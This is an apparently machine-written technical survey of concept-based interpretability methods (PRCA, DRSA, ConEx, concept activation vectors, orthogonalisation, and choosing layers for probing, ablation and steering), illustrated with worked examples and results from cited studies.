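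In the two-pixel example, Σ has the rows (16, 6) and (6, 0). Its eigenvalues are 18 and −2, with the eigenvectors (3, 1)/√10 and (1, −3)/√10. The most relevant direction therefore has a relevance of 9, and the other has −1. The second step divides these amounts between the pixels:

| | Direction (3, 1)/√10 | Direction (1, −3)/√10 | Ordinary heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Pixel 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
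| Both pixels | 9 | −1 | 8 |

The −1 in this table arises because both directions are at an angle to the one channel that affects the output. It is not evidence against the class, since the output is 2a₁ and no part of the activation lowers it. The same effect may be large in real networks. With Shapley values in VGG16, the most relevant direction had an average relevance of 44.69, while the whole activation had 17.22, so all other directions together must have had about −27.5. A direction's share therefore can't be read as a percentage of the decision.

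Chormai and colleagues also compared PRCA with other single directions in their patch-deletion test, where lower scores are better. In VGG16 with LRP, PRCA scored 5.36, compared with 7.67 for the most relevant single channel, 7.92 for the first principal component and 9.28 for a random direction. PRCA's lead over the heatmap of the full activation did not hold in NFNet-F0 (a more recent image classifier), in ResNet18 or with Shapley values.

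PRCA can also help when someone has tampered with an explanation. An attacker can change an image imperceptibly so that its heatmap resembles that of an unrelated picture. Chormai and colleagues did this to 50 photographs of Tibetan terriers. The manipulated heatmaps were closer to the attacker's target than to the original heatmaps, but their PRCA parts were closer to the originals.

### Dividing the relevance among several subspaces

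One direction with high relevance may combine several concepts. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) looks for K subspaces that are each highly relevant in some images. For subspace k and image n, let R⁺_kn be the relevance if it is positive and 0 otherwise. DRSA chooses U to maximise

J = ((√m_1 + … + √m_K) / K)², with m_k = √(average of (R⁺_kn)² over the images)

Squaring R⁺_kn gives extra weight to images in which a subspace is very relevant, so the method favors subspaces that are highly relevant in a few images over ones that are slightly relevant in all of them. Taking the square root of m_k has the opposite effect across subspaces and discourages solutions in which one subspace has all the relevance.

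Suppose two images have the activations (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the output is a₁ + a₂, so c = (1, 1). PRCA would choose the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, which has a relevance of 4 in both images and leaves 0 for the perpendicular direction. DRSA compares the possible pairs of directions:

| Pair of directions | Relevance in image 1 | Relevance in image 2 | m_1 and m_2 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 | 2.83 and 2.83 | 2.83 |
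| (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 1 |

DRSA scores the first pair higher because it assigns each image its own concept. DRSA has no other information about what a concept is, so its objective does little to separate two concepts that always contribute together.

The objective has no closed-form solution, so Chormai and colleagues started from a random rotation matrix and alternated between a small step that increased the objective and a correction that made the matrix's columns perpendicular again. They repeated this 5,000 times from each of three starting points and kept the best result. For each class, they used 10,000 activations from 20 grid positions in each of 500 images. In VGG16, this took about 10 minutes on one graphics card.

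### Patch-flipping scores

To test DRSA, Chormai and colleagues extended patch deletion to several heatmaps. At each step, they deleted the image patches ranked highest in each concept's heatmap. The table shows the area under the output curve for four subspaces. Scores are comparable only within a column, because the networks' outputs have different scales.

| Way of dividing the activation | VGG16, LRP | NFNet-F0, LRP | ResNet18, LRP | VGG16, Shapley |
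|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 | 5.54 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 | 3.23 | 2.96 |
| Channels grouped by Network Dissection | 3.36 | – | – | 3.30 |
| DRSA with c replaced by a | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.40 | 2.76 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.52 |

DRSA has the best score in every column, although in NFNet-F0 it ties with the version that does not use the network's response. Comparing it with an undivided heatmap overstates the benefit of learning the subspaces. In VGG16 with LRP, DRSA improves the score by 3.16, but random subspaces improve it by 1.90, or 60% of that. Random subspaces do not correspond to any concept, and they probably score well because four different heatmaps spread the deleted patches over more of the object. With Shapley values, they also score better than the channels that Network Dissection had matched to labelled concepts.

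The fairest measure of what DRSA adds is therefore its lead over random subspaces, which is 1.26 in VGG16 with LRP. Of this, 0.87 comes from patterns in the activations alone and 0.39 from taking the network's response into account.

### Watermarks and butterflies

DRSA needed no labels to find the subspace that responds to the Chinese watermarks on photographs of cartons. To correct the network, Chormai and colleagues computed how far the subspace's relevance in an image exceeded the average for cartons and subtracted the excess from the "carton" output. They subtracted only the excess because the subspace also contained contributions unrelated to the watermark.

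They tested the correction on cartons and four classes that VGG16 often confuses with them, such as crates and envelopes. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the non-carton images lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The correction recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on images with added watermarks recovered 4.8, but retraining requires the analyst to know about the watermark and be able to reproduce it.

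In the butterfly study, Chormai and colleagues looked for eight subspaces in NFNet-F0, using 125 photographs of each of six kinds of butterfly. They matched a subspace to a class if its 75th percentile of relevance within the class exceeded its 85th percentile over all the butterflies. This gave ten matches, including these:

| What the subspace responds to | Matching butterflies |
|---|---|
| Yellow surfaces | Ringlet, sulphur |
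| White dots | Monarch, admiral |
| Orange and black pattern | Monarch |
| Orange pattern | Admiral |
| Dotted pattern on the wings | Ringlet |

So monarchs and admirals share one property and differ in another. The ringlet is especially interesting because its wings have both yellow surfaces and a dotted pattern, which belong to different subspaces.

This is still only weak evidence that DRSA can separate colour from texture. Chormai and colleagues named the subspaces by looking at heatmaps of selected images, and did not change the colour or the dots to see which subspace responded. The subspace for the orange and black pattern also combines colour and texture.

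### What spatial scores cannot test

Patch flipping rewards concepts that lie in different parts of an image. So does a second measure that Chormai and colleagues used, called separability:

S = Σ_p max_k R_pk − max_k Σ_p R_pk

The first term takes the highest concept relevance at each pixel and sums these values over all pixels. The second is the total relevance of the strongest concept. Chormai and colleagues designed this measure for patterns that occupy different parts of the image. In VGG16 with LRP, DRSA scored 7.24, the version of DRSA that ignores the network's response scored 5.03, and random subspaces scored 2.16.

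The yellow wing with dark dots shows what this measure misses. The colour classifier's heatmap was 6, 3 and 1 for the middle of the wing, its edge and the mostly leafy patch. Here are two ways of dividing it:

| Division | Heatmap 1 | Heatmap 2 | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| By concept: yellow, dots | 5.4, 2.7, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0 |
| By region: middle, everything else | 6, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 1 | 4 |

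The division by concept is correct but gets the lowest possible score, while the division by region scores higher even though it carries no information about colour or texture. Patch flipping also fails to reward the correct division. The heatmaps for yellow and dots rank the three patches in the same order, so deleting patches from both gives the same curve as using the ordinary heatmap.

A better test would change one property on the same pixels and leave the other alone. The analyst could use images of wings in all four combinations of yellow or white and dotted or plain, and a network known to rely on colour, texture or both. The test would have four steps:

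1. Learn the subspaces from images in which colour and texture vary independently.
2. On some of the images, find out which subspace responds to colour and which to dots.
3. On the remaining images, replace yellow with a grey of the same brightness, then separately remove the dots.
4. Measure what share of the change in relevance falls on the correct subspace, and compare it with the share for random subspaces.

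In the example, removing the yellow should lower the relevance of "yellow" from 9 to 0 and leave "dots" at 1. If relevance is divided by region instead, it would fall from 6 to 0.6 in the middle and from 4 to 0.4 elsewhere. Both regions lose 90%, so neither isolates colour. The changes should also add up to the fall in the network's output, from 10 to 1.

The watermark study comes closest to such a test, because it compared a subspace's relevance with labels for whether a concept was present. But it covered only one concept, which had a distinctive shape that the network could recognise without separating two properties of the same surface.

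### Starting from named concepts

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts from words instead of patterns in the activations. A language model lists visible attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model outlines them in photographs. ConEx keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the class's images and if the outlined attributes cover enough of the object. For ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts.

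For each concept, ConEx computes a mean-difference CAV from 100 segments that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts. It hides the rest of each image from the network so that the background does not affect the CAV. It then uses the CAV to compute the concept's contribution at each grid position, much as *Visual-TCAV* does, but with LRP instead of Integrated Gradients. ConEx does not propagate each concept's relevance back to the pixels, so its heatmaps are no finer than the layer's grid, which is 7 × 7 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50.

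ConEx adds up the concept heatmaps to get one heatmap for the class. It weights each by the relative drop in the class probability when the region where the concept is most present is blacked out. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the combined heatmap did slightly better than the best of eight other methods. It scored 59.11 against 58.03 when pixels were inserted in order of relevance (higher is better) and 8.49 against 9.53 when they were deleted (lower is better).

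Elisha and colleagues also asked 58 people to match a concept highlighted in an image to one of five sets of examples. Participants chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% for two methods that discover concepts without using words. This suggests that people find the concepts easy to recognise, but the test does not measure how much each concept contributes to the output.

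A more direct test used artificial birds. The researchers removed one body part at a time and compared the drop in the output with that part's relevance. ConEx scored 0.64, the highest of the six methods compared. The score is 0.5 plus half the average rank correlation, so the correlation was only 0.28, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

None of these tests shows that ConEx can separate colour from texture on the same pixels. The bird's beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail lie in different places, and a concept such as "yellow beak" combines a colour with a part. If "yellow" and "dotted" covered the same region of a wing, blacking it out would remove both, and the two concepts would receive the same weight whichever one the network used. The artificial birds would be a good basis for a better test if researchers changed the colour or pattern of a part instead of removing it.

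### The choice of layer

The studies of concept heatmaps give little guidance on which layer to use. Achtibat and colleagues chose layers arbitrarily from the upper, middle and lower parts of their networks to illustrate the method. Chormai and colleagues used these layers:

| Network and task | Layer |
|---|---|
| VGG16, all experiments except the layer comparison | Conv4_3, the tenth of 13 convolutional layers |
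| NFNet-F0, main comparison | Stage 2 of 4 |
| NFNet-F0, butterflies | Stage 1 of 4 |
| ResNet18, scenes | Layer 4, the last group of convolutional layers |

The earlier stage may suit butterflies because they differ in colours and small patterns, which a network can represent before it represents whole objects. Recognising scenes depends on larger parts of the image, so a late layer may suit that task. But Chormai and colleagues did not compare stages for either task.

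A comparison of Conv3_3, Conv4_3 and Conv5_3 in VGG16 tested whether DRSA's lead over the version that ignores the network's response depended on the layer. DRSA generally did better at all three. This makes the result for Conv4_3 more credible, but it doesn't show that Conv4_3 is the best layer. Patch-flipping and separability scores are poorly suited to choosing the best layer, because they can favour one whose concepts occupy separate places in the image over one that separates properties of the same surface.

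Elisha and colleagues compared layers by the quality of their concepts. They revealed or hid an image's concepts in order of importance and measured the network's output. They also measured the average cosine similarity between each CAV and the activations of new segments that show the concept.

| Network and layer | Concepts revealed (higher is better) | Concepts hidden (lower is better) | Similarity |
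|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, layer 1 of 12 | 34.86 | 11.03 | 0.49 |
| ViT-B, layer 6 | 35.38 | 10.39 | 0.54 |
| ViT-B, layer 12 | 32.40 | 11.89 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-50, third from last | 50.39 | 9.15 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-50, second from last | 50.84 | 9.02 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50, last convolutional layer | 51.10 | 8.83 | 0.68 |

The middle layer, layer 6, did best in ViT-B, a vision transformer, and the last convolutional layer did best in ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 comparison covers only the end of the network and shows small differences. Similarities from different layers are also hard to compare, because activations in some layers all point in roughly the same direction. For vision transformers, ConEx only measures how important concepts are for a whole class and doesn't produce heatmaps for individual images, so the advantage of layer 6 may not carry over to heatmaps.

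An analyst who needs separate heatmaps for two properties, such as colour and texture, can run the editing test at several layers. The best layer is the one where changing the colour mostly changes the relevance of "yellow" and changing the texture mostly changes the relevance of "dotted". If several layers do equally well, the earliest will usually give the finest-grained heatmaps in a convolutional network.

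## When the probe direction mixes the concept with others

Even at a well-chosen layer, an accurate probe can have a direction that represents other concepts besides the labeled one. If most of the yellow wings in the examples also have dots, the CAV for "yellow" may partly be a CAV for "dotted". This problem is separate from the overlap of concepts in an ordinary heatmap. It affects everything computed from the CAV, including TCAV scores and concept heatmaps.

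### When a direction is entangled

Nicolson and colleagues define entanglement by how a CAV responds to a concept it wasn't trained on. Let v be the CAV for concept 1. It is entangled with concept 2 if

a⁺ · v > a⁻ · v

for every activation a⁺ of an example that shows concept 2 and every activation a⁻ of an example that does not. A single exception breaks this condition, so in practice Nicolson and colleagues compare the distributions of the two sets of scores. The examples with and without concept 2 should not also differ in concept 1, because then even a perfect CAV would satisfy the inequality.

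Suppose a layer has two channels, one that responds only to yellow and one that responds only to dots, and the analyst has six photographs of wings:

| Wing | Photographs | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, dotted | 2 | (1, 1) |
| Yellow, plain | 1 | (1, 0) |
| White, dotted | 1 | (0, 1) |
| White, plain | 2 | (0, 0) |

The yellow wings average (1, 2/3) and the white ones (0, 1/3), so the mean-difference CAV for "yellow" is (1, 1/3). By the same calculation, the CAV for "dotted" is (1/3, 1). The two CAVs have a cosine similarity of 0.6, although the network represents the concepts on separate channels. If a class output were a₂, the amount of dots, a step along the "yellow" CAV would raise it for every image, so "yellow" would get a TCAV score of 1 even though the output does not depend on colour.

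### Where the mixing comes from

Here, the concepts appear together in the probe examples. Nicolson and colleagues seem to have found a real case in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where "hedge" was among the concepts most similar to "sidewalk". Many of the hedge photographs also showed a path or road.

A probe can even pick up a concept that the network has never encountered. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artefact. They then probed it with images to which they had added the artefact, mostly images of melanomas, so the probe could predict the artefact from the network's representation of melanoma. As the correlation between artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the artefact's share of the probe scores for all 18 concepts and classes rose to as much as 12%.

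Concepts can also co-occur in the network's own training data. If red always appears with a triangle there, the network doesn't need to represent the two separately, so even well-chosen probe examples may reveal only one direction for both.

CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts have negative cosine similarities. Where each object has only one colour, Nicolson and colleagues found that the CAVs for red, green and blue pointed partly away from each other, so the CAV for red also represented "not blue" and "not green". They attribute this to the network, but the negative examples used to compute the CAVs may be enough to cause it. If a network encodes n equally common colours in perpendicular directions of equal strength, and the analyst compares each colour with random images, the cosine between any two mean-difference CAVs is −1/(n − 1), or −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. As this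 predicts, Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative similarities in a dataset with six colours than in one with three.

Finally, a network may represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A layer with d dimensions has at most d perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others. The overlap causes little interference if the features are rarely active together. Superposition cannot explain the negative similarities between colours, because that network had more neurons than features.

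### Red triangles in the Elements dataset

Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a dataset of artificial images, to study CAVs in networks whose task is fully known. Each image contains four objects, and the researcher controls properties such as colour, shape, texture and position. In the simple version, each object is red, green or blue; a square, circle, triangle or plus sign; and solid, spotted or striped. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", and an image can belong to several classes. An image belongs to the "striped triangles" class only if at least one object is both striped and a triangle.

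The researchers trained a small convolutional network on each of three versions of the data and compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle":

| Version | Link between red and triangle | Similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | None: all combinations are equally likely | No positive association |
| E2 | Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have other colours | Slightly positive |
| E3 | All red objects are triangles, and all triangles are red | Almost as high as between CAVs for the same concept |

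In the E1 network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles" at several layers. In the E2 network, "red" also had a high score, yet the network made no errors on the 2,374 of 5,000 test images that contained striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably didn't use red, and that "red" scored high because its CAV pointed partly towards "triangle".

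The network made no errors, so it did not need red to recognize a triangle. Otherwise it would have missed the green and blue striped triangles. But it could still have treated red as extra evidence for a triangle, which would never cause a mistake in E2 because every red object there is a triangle. Testing the network on striped red squares would show whether it did, but E2 has none.

It is also unclear how much of the mixing came from the network rather than from the examples used to train the CAVs. The positive examples for each version contained only combinations that occur in that version, so in E2 every example of "red" showed red triangles. In E3, the examples of "red" and of "triangle" showed only red triangles, so the two CAVs would have been nearly identical in any network. Probing all three networks with E1 images would show what each had learned. The experiment still shows that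 a CAV can be accurate on its own examples but give a misleading TCAV score.

### Negative examples in the melanoma case

The negative examples can change what a CAV means even when the positive examples stay the same. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with a ResNet-50 they had trained to recognise melanoma. They used 70 images for each of 12 clinical concepts, such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures". The CAVs were 50–65% accurate when the negatives were random images, and 60–75% accurate when the negatives were images in which experts had marked the feature as absent.

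But the more accurate CAVs had implausible cosine similarities. "Regular vascular structures" had a negative or zero cosine with every concept except its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", with which its cosine was 0.11. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the opposites became similar because they shared negative images.

A small calculation supports this explanation. Suppose visible vessels move the activation by p in one direction, and their regularity moves it by t or −t in a perpendicular direction. Compared with images without vessels, the two CAVs are (p, t) and (p, −t), and their cosine is

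(p² − t²) / (p² + t²)

This is positive whenever the presence of vessels has a larger effect than their regularity. Both CAVs then mostly represent the presence of visible vessels. Comparing irregular vessels directly with regular ones would cancel p and leave only the difference in regularity.

With both sets of negatives, irregular and atypical features had high TCAV scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, so the scores did not reveal a problem with the CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, because one was too inaccurate and the other did not seem to represent the intended concepts.

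### How to check a direction

A matrix of cosine similarities is a quick first check. Nicolson and colleagues trained 30 CAVs per concept, each with a different set of random negatives, and averaged the cosines between CAVs from different sets. The diagonal shows how reproducible each concept's direction is, and the other entries show which concepts overlap. Repeating the matrix at several layers helps the analyst spot relations that make no sense, such as similar directions for opposites. A high value can also be harmless, as in ImageNet, where "field" was most similar to "grass" and "earth".

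Closely related concepts can have nearly perpendicular vectors, so a low cosine does not prove that two concepts are unrelated. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports a test in two language models with 120 pairs of a mathematical concept and a more general one that includes it. If the vectors have equal lengths, the reported values imply cosines of about 0.1 for these pairs and 0.02 for unrelated concepts.

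Testing the probe on examples that break the correlation is a stronger check. For the wings, the analyst needs all four combinations of yellow or white and dotted or plain. The CAV (1, 1/3) gives yellow dotted wings a score of 4/3, yellow plain wings 1, white dotted wings 1/3 and white plain wings 0. A threshold of 2/3 still separates yellow from white perfectly, so accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. The analyst should measure how much each property changes the score while the other stays fixed. Here yellow adds 1 and dots add 1/3.

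*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. In the training data, the context largely predicts the label, while the test data weakens, removes or reverses this link. For harmful requests, the context is whether a prompt is direct or disguised, for example as role-play. A direction can fail such a test either because it picked up the context or because the model encodes the concept differently in each context. The paper's method, CARE, therefore learns one direction shared by all contexts and a perpendicular correction for each context. Under these shifts, it measured concepts more accurately than ordinary probes did.

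Moderate correlations between concepts may do little harm if the probe is a trained classifier. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and topic, and varied how often two of these properties occurred together. Logistic regression probes got worse only once the correlation reached about 0.5. The dataset had more than 380,000 training sentences, so 0.5 may not be a safe limit for a CAV trained on 70 images.

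### Removing the correlation from the examples

The best remedy is to match the negatives to the positives, as for any layer sweep. For a feature that merely accompanies a class, such as a watermark on photographs of cartons, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all examples from the same class. Comparing carton photographs with and without the watermark keeps carton features out of the CAV.

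Where matched examples are hard to find, the analyst can label every example for all the concepts and estimate their directions together. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, use ridge regression for this:

B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ YᵀZ/n

Z contains the activations of n examples and Y their concept labels, both with the averages subtracted. The small penalty α stabilises the result. Each row of B is the direction of one concept after accounting for the others. For the six wings, with α close to zero, this gives the correct directions (1, 0) and (0, 1).

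Zhou and Gerych tested the method on 256 visual concepts in a 256-dimensional layer they had added to an image encoder. They measured overlap as the root mean square of the cosines between concept directions. It was 0.171 for mean differences and 0.111 for joint regression on the same activations, so about a third of the overlap came from concepts that co-occurred in the labels. Random directions in 256 dimensions would have an overlap of 0.0625. But regression can account only for labelled concepts, and a language model had assigned these labels.

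If two concepts always occur together, regression cannot determine which of them is responsible for a change in activations. Rane and colleagues assign shared variation to the concept or class that contributes more strongly. Under this rule, the microscope artefact received less than 1% in the last two layers of the network that had not been trained on it. The rule reduces false alarms, but it is a convention, and Rane and colleagues recommend following up with targeted tests.

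### Forcing the directions apart

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, change the CAVs instead of the examples. They train all CAVs together and add a penalty for directions that are not perpendicular:

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV measures how well each direction fits its own concept. The rows of C are the CAVs scaled to length 1, so CCᵀ is the matrix of their cosine similarities, and the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between CCᵀ and the identity matrix I. Two CAVs with a cosine of 0.6 add 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 to the penalty. The weight α balances fitting the concepts against making the directions orthogonal, and a targeted version gives selected pairs a larger or smaller weight. The network doesn't change. The layer needs many more dimensions than there are concepts, or the directions can't both fit their concepts and be nearly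 orthogonal.

The researchers applied this to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, and to networks that recognise blond hair. The CAVs became almost perfectly perpendicular, while their average AUROC generally fell only slightly. In VGG16, "Young" lost the most AUROC, "Pale Skin" gained the most, and "Black Hair" hardly changed. Values of α between 0.0001 and 1 worked well, but much larger ones caused a sharp drop in AUROC because the directions, though perpendicular, no longer matched their concepts.

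In CelebA, people with blond hair seldom wear neckties. The heatmaps for the original "blond hair" CAV therefore showed negative relevance on the necktie, and those for the "necktie" CAV showed it on the hair. After orthogonalisation, most of this negative relevance disappeared, and each heatmap still marked the correct region. However, these are selected examples, and the case is easy because hair and neckties occupy different pixels.

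In a second experiment, Erogullari and colleagues tested whether the new directions affected the network more specifically. They added a timestamp to 40% of the blond photographs and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box, which often appeared with the timestamp. The network learned to rely on the timestamp. Removing the original timestamp CAV from the activations raised accuracy slightly on images with timestamps but clearly lowered it on clean images. When they removed the orthogonalised CAV instead, the network did well on both.

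A probe that can no longer use correlated concepts has less information, so we should expect it to lose some accuracy. Zhou and Gerych also trained the added layer to make the directions more perpendicular. On the 174 concepts they used for this comparison, the average AUROC was 0.868 with this training, compared with 0.907 for mean differences without it. A lower score can result from a more specific direction, but it can also mean that the direction has moved away from the concept.

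### The network's structure or the analyst's

Whether orthogonalisation improves a CAV depends on why the directions overlapped. For the six wings, pushing (1, 1/3) and (1/3, 1) apart equally until they are perpendicular gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the network's own directions. Now suppose a second network really does encode yellow as (1, 0) and dots as (0.6, 0.8), and the examples are perfectly balanced. The cosine between the CAVs is again 0.6, but this time they are correct. The table shows how three possible directions for "yellow" respond in this second network:

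| Direction for "yellow" | Change when yellow is added | Change when dots are added |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| After orthogonalisation, (0.95, −0.32) | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Pseudo-inverse, (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

The orthogonalised direction no longer matches the network's encoding of yellow, and it still responds to dots. The pseudo-inverse, which Chormai and colleagues use to divide relevance among CAVs that are not perpendicular, measures yellow without responding to dots. Both networks have a cosine of 0.6, so the cosine matrix cannot show which case applies, but examples that break the correlation between yellow and dots can.

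Angles also depend on the scale of each channel. In a ReLU network, doubling one channel and halving the weights applied to it leaves every output unchanged. But the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. Directions that are perpendicular in one network may therefore not be perpendicular in another that computes the same outputs.

There is nevertheless a theoretical reason to expect perpendicular directions in some layers. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) considers linear classifiers trained on only some combinations of concepts. It proves that the concepts must have perpendicular directions if these classifiers also recognise all the other combinations and give the same probabilities whichever valid set they were trained on. The paper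 found this structure only in part in existing image encoders, and encoders with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

The theorem applies to layers that feed directly into a linear classifier, so it has little bearing on earlier ones. It also concerns concepts that can occur in any combination, but CelebA's labels include some that exclude each other by definition, such as "No Beard" and "Goatee". Forcing their CAVs to be perpendicular would hide a real relation, so the analyst should give such pairs little weight in the penalty.

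Even separate directions may have overlapping effects. When Mueller and colleagues changed single features of a sparse autoencoder in two language models, they often affected several unrelated concepts. Yet the effect of changing two features together was almost exactly the sum of their individual effects, so the features were not interacting. Mueller and colleagues warn that methods that aim for perpendicular features may not find independent mechanisms, so an orthogonalised CAV is best treated as a hypothesis. The timestamp experiment supports one such hypothesis because it measured the network's behaviour as well as the angles.

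### What another layer can and cannot do

Moving the split point can help if the network separates the concepts, or drops one of them, at another depth. Rane and colleagues compared their clean skin cancer classifier with one that had learned to use the microscope artefact. Both encoded the artefact in early layers. The clean network had filtered it out by four layers before the output, but it remained prominent throughout the other network. Moving to an earlier layer can also help, since deep layers of a classifier sometimes merge concepts that earlier layers kept separate.

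A deeper layer may separate only some of the examples, as Goldberg and colleagues found for image patches. For "joy", no single threshold separated the joyful tokens from the rest.

Changing the layer cannot separate two concepts that always appear together in the examples. For example, if every yellow wing is dotted and every white wing is plain, the labels for "yellow" and "dotted" are identical. The two probes then have the same training data at every layer and learn the same direction. In principle, a few images of yellow wings without dots are enough to tell the concepts apart, and an analyst can often make them by editing photographs.

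The analyst should therefore balance the examples before comparing layers, and can then apply the editing test for concept heatmaps to the probe's score at each layer. If dots still have a large effect on the "yellow" score at every layer, the network may not represent the two concepts in separate directions. The pseudo-inverse is worth trying before the analyst concludes that a linear probe cannot isolate "yellow".

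## Testing whether the network uses the concept, and what to do when layers disagree

An accurate probe does not show that the network uses a concept. To test that, the analyst has to change the activation at a layer and see how the output responds. The result depends on the layer and the kind of change.

### Three tests of use

The common tests all move an activation along the concept's direction v, but by different amounts. TCAV looks at an infinitely small step and records only whether the class output rises. Removal, often called directional ablation, subtracts everything the activation has along v:

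a′ = a − (a · v)v

Steering adds the direction instead. Bajwa and Poesio scale each direction so that a coefficient of 1 corresponds to the gap between the average activations with and without the behaviour, and they test coefficients from −2 to 2. Without this scaling, the same coefficient would steer more strongly at some layers than at others.

These tests can disagree even at a single layer, as in the two-neuron network used earlier. Its zebra output is 2 · max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 5) − a₁, and its CAV for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6). The average projection onto the CAV is 7.4 for striped images and 2.4 for plain ones, a gap of 5. The table gives the derivative for three zebra images and the change in output after each larger step.

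| Zebra image | Output | Derivative | Direction removed | Projection set to 2.4 | Gap of 5 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | 3 | 2 | −2.88 | −4.80 | +10 |
| (4, 2) | −2 | 2 | +1.52 | −0.40 | +10 |
| (1, 2) | −1 | −0.8 | +1.60 | −0.32 | +6 |

For the image at (4, 2), a small step towards "striped" raises the output, but fully removing the concept also raises it, by 1.52. Full removal takes the projection down to zero, far below the 2.4 of the plain images. This removes much of a₁, and a₁ lowers the output. Setting the projection to the plain average instead keeps the activation closer to what the network normally receives, and the output falls, as the effect of the small step would suggest. For the image at (1, 2), the derivative is negative, but adding the full gap raises the output by 6 because it moves the activation past the threshold in the max term.

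To find out what would happen without the stripes, an analyst should set the projection to its average for plain images. TCAV takes less compute but describes only small changes around the existing images.

### Checking the tests

A TCAV score needs a baseline, because even a random direction raises the output for some images. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also train CAVs that separate one random set of images from another. The average score of these random CAVs is often very close to 0.5. They count a concept as significant only if its average score over 30 CAVs differs from the random average at p < 0.01.

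Removing a concept's direction also needs a baseline. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) removed directions for 17 concepts, such as deception and urgency, from 29 language models. This reduced separation at the final layer by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. Separation here is the distance between the average activations for inputs with and without the concept, relative to the spread within each group. Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction barely overlaps with any given direction. Removing the direction of an unrelated concept would be a stricter comparison.

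After removing a concept's estimated direction, the analyst should also check that the concept is gone. Henry reports that removal lowered a probe's score on held-out examples from 0.995 to 0.64 in GPT-2, but left it at about 0.95 in Gemma-2-2B. The 250 pairs of examples were probably too few for Gemma, since directions estimated from two halves of its data had a cosine similarity of only 0.76, compared with about 0.97 in seven other models. If a model's answers stay the same after an incomplete removal, the analyst cannot conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

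### Reading at one layer and intervening at another

The layer where a model seems to hold some information may not be the best place to change it. Peter Hase and co-authors tested this for facts in their 2023 paper *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They located facts by causal tracing, which adds noise to the words that name the subject, restores the original activations at one layer and measures how far the correct answer recovers. They then edited the weights of single layers to make the model give a different answer. The tracing results were almost useless for predicting which layer would be best to edit, and edits could succeed at layers that tracing had not picked out.

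Bajwa and Poesio later found a similar pattern for concept directions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the layer where steering works best can come well before the layer where a probe best detects the behaviour. One likely reason is that steering can only affect the computation that follows it. Near the output, a probe may still detect deception easily, but few layers remain for steering to influence.

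The best direction for probing can differ from the best direction for steering, just as the best layer can. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, logistic regression gave the best probes for deception and high-stakes situations, but mean differences steered better. This can happen if, for example, a concept adds 1 to channel 1, and channel 2 contains only noise that also affects channel 1. The best probe subtracts channel 2 to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1), but the concept moves activations along (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also lowers channel 2, which the concept never does, and later layers may respond to that. The pattern was reversed for sycophancy, which Bajwa and Poesio attribute partly to the data.

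They also measured whether steering changed the model's perception of a situation and whether it produced the behaviour. The two measures sometimes disagreed outright, so an analyst should decide which effect matters before looking for the best layer to steer.

Henry compared layers at which to remove a concept's direction. Separation often peaks at several layers of a model, and Henry divided the layers into regions around these peaks. One version of the experiment removed the direction at every peak layer. The other removed it just after each region ended, or at the final layer for the last region. Removing it at these later layers reduced final separation more than removing it at the peaks in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept (69%).

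Later layers have a built-in advantage in this comparison, because fewer layers remain to rebuild the concept before the measurement. Henry therefore compared each end-of-region layer with another layer at a similar depth. The end-of-region layers won 263 of 493 trials, or 53%, which is indistinguishable from chance. The original gain seems to come from depth alone. The control was imperfect, since most trials had to include at least one comparison layer from inside a region, but it gives no reason to treat the end of a region as special.

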